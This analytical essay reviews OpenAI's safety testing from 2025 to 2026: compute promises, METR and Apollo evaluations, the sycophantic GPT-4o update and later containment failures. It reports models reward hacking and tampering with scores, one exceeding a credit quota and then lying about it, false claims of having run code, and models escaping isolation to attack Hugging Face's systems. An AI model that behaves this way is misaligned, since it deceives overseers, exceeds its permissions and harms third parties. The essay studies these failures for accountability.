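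Mowshowitz also accuses Altman of never delivering the 20% of computing power that OpenAI had promised the team, and this is the best-supported item on his list. The New Yorker reported that the team got one to two per cent, and a researcher on the team told the magazine that most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. The team believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. When Jan Leike complained to Mira Murati, she reportedly told him to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the promise had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

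The two percentages are not quite comparable. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by one date, while the sources seem to describe a share of all the compute it had while the team was working. For that smaller share to equal the promised fifth, OpenAI's total would have had to grow ten to twenty times, which is very unlikely in the roughly ten months the team lasted. Murati's reported answer would also make no sense if OpenAI had been keeping its promise.

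Mowshowitz also accused Altman of cutting corners on safety work, based on the Financial Times article. *OpenAI Report Card* reports that OpenAI has since removed explicit references to safety from its mission statement, and that it dissolved four safety teams over about two years.

### Risk, regulation and a missing charge

Mowshowitz also writes that Altman used to talk openly about existential risk and now talks as if it did not exist. Taken literally, this is wrong, because Altman said at TED that there were big risks in bioterrorism, cyberattacks and models that improve themselves "in a way that leads to some sort of loss of control", which is the danger Mowshowitz worries about most.

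A weaker version of the charge is still fair. Altman gave those risks a few sentences and did not mention extinction, although he did say he cared about not destroying the world. In 2015 he wrote on his blog that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity in pursuit of some other goal. In "The Gentle Singularity", a June 2025 essay, he promised instead that "we'll all get better stuff". According to the New Yorker, he still admitted there that nobody had solved the problem of aligning AI with human aims, but compared the problem to the algorithms that keep people scrolling on Instagram. Mowshowitz made the point better in 2026, writing that Altman plays the risks up or down as it suits him.

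The TED interview is also evidence against the charge that Altman tells people artificial general intelligence will arrive without changing their lives much. He told Anderson that his own son would grow up amid "incredible material abundance" and very rapid change, and would look back on the present with pity. If Altman played down anything on stage, it was the danger of this change.

Mowshowitz says that Altman pledged to support regulation and that OpenAI then lobbied against bills such as SB 1047, a Californian proposal for safety rules on the largest models. At TED, Altman backed away from licensing, which fits this criticism, as does the New Yorker's account of OpenAI privately opposing measures close to those he had called for in public. After the break-in at Hugging Face, though, OpenAI asked California's governor for stronger rules, including independent audits and shutdown controls.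 *OpenAI Report Card* acknowledges the request but objects that the company's own reforms are still voluntary.

A reader of the post thought the list missed the worst example. OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it, and could withhold equity they had already earned if they refused. The reader argued that outmanoeuvring Musk or the board was arguably fair play between powerful people, whereas this was an unprovoked threat against Altman's own staff and a better guide to his character. The Decoder reports that Todor Markov, who signed the brief, alleges that Altman misled employees about the agreements. The omission is surprising in a post about safety testing, because people who could lose their equity for criticising OpenAI had good reason to keep quiet about how it tested its models.

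## How OpenAI tested the models it released afterwards

OpenAI released o3 and the smaller o4-mini on 16 April 2025, five days after the Financial Times article and one day after Mowshowitz's post. The models' system card is the best public record of the tests that the newspaper's sources complained about.

### o3

OpenAI (2025) says METR worked on the two models for 15 days. METR says three weeks, and both figures could be right if OpenAI counted working days. METR evaluated earlier checkpoints, although OpenAI says its outside assessors also received the final launch candidates.

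METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It put o3's at about an hour and a half, longer than any other public model's and above what METR had projected from past progress. METR also found o3 reward hacking in between 1% and 2% of its attempts, which OpenAI rounded down to 1% in its summary. In one task, making a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 attempts.

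Mowshowitz quotes METR's report at length in his review of the release, *o3 Will Use Its Tools For You*. METR found cheating in seven of 164 attempts at a set of AI research tasks, and wrote that if it had mishandled those seven, o3 would have scored well above human experts. METR also admitted that it had made no effort to draw out the models' full abilities, gave them only basic tools and did not see their internal reasoning. Three engineer-weeks of such effort on o1 had more than doubled its score on an early version of the time-horizon measure.

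METR called this a minor limitation and Mowshowitz called it a major one. He is right about the measurement, since a score that might double with three weeks' work is a poor estimate of what a model can do. But the limitation probably didn't change the verdict on o3. Doubling o3's score would give a time horizon of about three hours, and seven months later METR judged a model with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes to be low-risk. METR had already had similar difficulty with o1-preview, which it tested in September 2024 without being able to confidently set an upper limit on the model's capabilities.

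Apollo Research found that o3 and o4-mini schemed less than o1 in its tests but still deceived people. In one test, the model had a quota of 100 computing credits and instructions not to change it. It raised the quota to 500, then told an administrator it had kept to the original limit. Apollo thought catastrophic harm from such behaviour was unlikely. Pattern Labs, a security company, reported that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy hacking challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. OpenAI does not say how long either company had to test the models.

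The card partly addresses the newspaper's complaint about checkpoints. OpenAI ran its automated evaluations throughout training and again on the launch candidates, so it checked the final versions for late gains. But the people who looked for unsafe answers to images used several checkpoints, and OpenAI pooled their results, so readers can't tell how the released version performed on that test.

The complaint about fine-tuning is better supported. For its biology tests, OpenAI trained a "helpful-only" version of o3, which answers even dangerous requests. This training removes the model's refusals but does not teach it virology. OpenAI reports no biology test of a version trained on specialist data, and concedes that further fine-tuning could bring out behaviour its tests missed.

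The omission matters because o3 was close to OpenAI's threshold for High capability. OpenAI wrote that several biology evaluations indicated its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would have met that threshold. With web access, the helpful-only o3 beat the median expert on questions about faulty laboratory procedures, but not the experts' consensus answers.

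Mowshowitz thought that people who cared had made strong efforts, much better than those at many other companies, but that the efforts were still inadequate. He called the testing period "clearly inadequate". He praised OpenAI for publishing the card on time, when Google still had none for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It made him nervous that OpenAI had issued a new framework just before releasing a model under it. He did not believe that OpenAI had adjusted the framework to let o3 through, but said he would have no way of knowing if it had.

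Some of o3's faults were not due to a lack of testing time. Before the launch, OpenAI found that o3 made up answers to questions about people 33% of the time, compared with 16% for o1. It published these results and released the model anyway. Transluce, a research group that tested a pre-release version, found that o3 often claimed to have run computer code when it could not, and made up excuses when challenged.

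### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI realised that something was wrong. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and took about a day to finish.

OpenAI explained the mistake a few days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). During training it had started to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy, the technical name for this kind of flattery. The model did well in automated evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users, but some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.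 OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results, which it later admitted was "the wrong call".

The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest error was trusting automated tests and user trials over the human testers (Willison, 2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* concluded that OpenAI had released the update prematurely. The update wasn't ready, but a few more days of the same evaluations would hardly have helped, because none of them measured the fault.

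The episode is better evidence about whether automated tests are adequate than about whether OpenAI allowed enough time for testing. OpenAI had just defended its shorter tests by saying that automation made them more efficient. But the automated tests passed a faulty model, even though people who had simply talked to it noticed that something was off. Mowshowitz had made a similar point two weeks earlier, when he said that testers need time to think and probe.

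The episode also weakens Altman's argument at TED that a company moving too fast would have had visible problems with its products, since OpenAI had one within two weeks of the interview. Iterative deployment still worked roughly as intended, because OpenAI noticed the fault in use and reversed it within days. By then, however, some people who had gone to ChatGPT for personal advice may already have acted on what it told them.

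OpenAI promised that hallucination, deception and personality problems could block a launch from then on, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions. Until then, it had used its hallucination and deception tests more to track progress than to block releases, which probably explains why it released o3 even though o3 invented answers about people twice as often as o1.

### More access, but no more time

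For GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI gave METR much more access and information. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said that wider access and better methods had made the evaluation more meaningful than those of past models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown*. METR used another AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning, which helped it conclude that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about anything that might make the results misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* calls the evaluation "a big step forward".

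OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) adds that biology and cybersecurity testers tried GPT-5 both with and without its safeguards. It also describes tests of gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI released. OpenAI fine-tuned this model as an attacker might, to see whether it could reach High capability in biology or hacking. Outside experts spent several weeks reviewing the method, and OpenAI changed it in response. This testing matched what OpenAI's April 2025 framework still suggested for models with public weights, but it does not restore the company's older promise to fine-tune for each kind of misuse.

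METR published a timeline of its next OpenAI evaluation, which covered the programming model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and took two weeks in November 2025. METR received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second was the final version. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report on 14 November and published on 19 November, so it had at most a week to collect most of the results it published.

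This is much the same problem the Financial Times described in April. METR had two weeks, no more than it had with o3, and spent most of the first week on results it had to replace. OpenAI did at least tell METR about the bug and let it test the final version.

The same report is also good evidence that automation saves time. METR used a monitor built on GPT-5 to search 385 runs for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and people checked those by hand and confirmed 14. In an earlier trial, the monitor had caught 95% of known cases. A small team could hardly have read all 385 runs closely in the time available. METR still relied on unverified assurances from OpenAI, including one that OpenAI had not trained the model to hide its reasoning.

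METR had even better access when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, including the final checkpoint, the model's raw reasoning and a version METR calls "railfree". But Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same set-up, and METR's estimate of its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating.

| | o3 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | GPT-5.6 Sol |
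|---|---|---|---|
| METR's testing time | 15 days | Two weeks | Not stated |
| Version tested | Earlier checkpoints | Early checkpoint, then the final one | Final checkpoint |
| Access to the model's reasoning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Time horizon if cheating counts as failure | 1.5 hours | 2 hours 42 minutes | 11.3 hours |
| Time horizon if cheating counts as success | About 5 minutes longer | 3 hours 50 minutes | Over 270 hours |

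METR changed its set of tasks between these evaluations, so the horizons are only roughly comparable, but the change in the last two rows is far too large for that to explain. How METR counted cheating made little difference to o3's estimate but changed Sol's more than twentyfold. When METR left out the cheating attempts, it estimated a horizon of 71 hours, with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours. It does not consider any of the three figures robust.

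METR still concluded that Sol did not reach the Critical level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this largely on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. The inference is reasonable, but METR had to rely on the company's own numbers, which outside testers are supposed to check.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see and that OpenAI had told it about incidents inside the company. It would worry more if a later model appeared much better behaved, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks nobody can settle whether a model has learned this through ordinary tests before release, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. If that is right, giving testers more time with a finished model would solve only part of the problem.

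OpenAI also has some control over what outside testers publish. The contract terms it released in November 2025 require testers to submit their work for written approval and treat anything learned from an unreleased model as confidential. A tester who had too little time, or found something alarming, might therefore need OpenAI's permission to say so. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, and says OpenAI's review of the Sol report didn't change its conclusions or tone. But it warns readers that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on private information, and tells them not to mistake the evaluation for formal oversight.

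### Harm before release

In July 2026, OpenAI's models did harm during a test, although everyone in the April 2025 dispute had assumed that a model becomes dangerous once the public can use it. OpenAI was evaluating the models' hacking ability internally, with reduced safeguards, when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. They then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

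*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the model mainly responsible was one OpenAI had built for research and did not plan to release, so a rule about testing before release might never have applied to it. More testing, which Mowshowitz had asked for, would also have kept the model longer in an environment that could not contain it. Thorough tests of dangerous abilities require secure isolation as well as time, and nobody in the 2025 argument had paid much attention to isolation.

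OpenAI later slowed its training, announcing on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest model it planned to release. It also put its largest planned training run on hold. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company was moving resources to safety, and eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules.

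The break-in was one reason. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for hacking. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached this level. A model at this level, given the right tools, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model OpenAI had given this rating, and OpenAI said it needed stronger safeguards.

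OpenAI paused work a second time after a smaller failure. On 20 September, a research model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours before OpenAI stopped it. The company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added barriers.

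OpenAI has since built a central control system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, however, most of the delay came between the start of the human review and the shutdown, and the new system saves time only after someone has decided to give the order. OpenAI has partly dealt with this by making the system stop a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

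On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", so it doesn't yet claim to produce them.

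OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the reviews already in place. As 日本時事新聞 explains, OpenAI now divides a model's life into research, use by its own staff and release to the public, and a model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Before staff can use a model outside isolation, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and how easily people can monitor it. Before a public release, it runs further evaluations and brings in outside testers for the most capable models. It may stop training or withhold a release if the evidence is insufficient.

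This is an improvement on the process of April 2025, because staff use exposes a model to the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages well before launch. A standard based on evidence also makes more sense than a fixed number of days. The standard's weakness is that OpenAI decides when the evidence is good enough. The Safety Advisory Group may examine these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but neither is as independent of OpenAI as a regulator would be.

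A court may provide an outside check. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, two days before the document appeared, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. If the state wins, AI companies will have to consider their legal liability for what a model does during a test as well as after release.

Legislation has also changed since Daniel Kokotajlo complained that no rule required companies to disclose what their models could do. In May 2026, OpenAI explained how its practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says those duties depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, while the Preparedness Framework has no such threshold. California's act is mainly about disclosure and does not seem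 to set a minimum testing time. The European code covers model evaluation in more detail, so a minimum is more likely to come from there. Any effect on outside testers was hard to see at first, because METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max came three months after the EU's duties for such models took effect.
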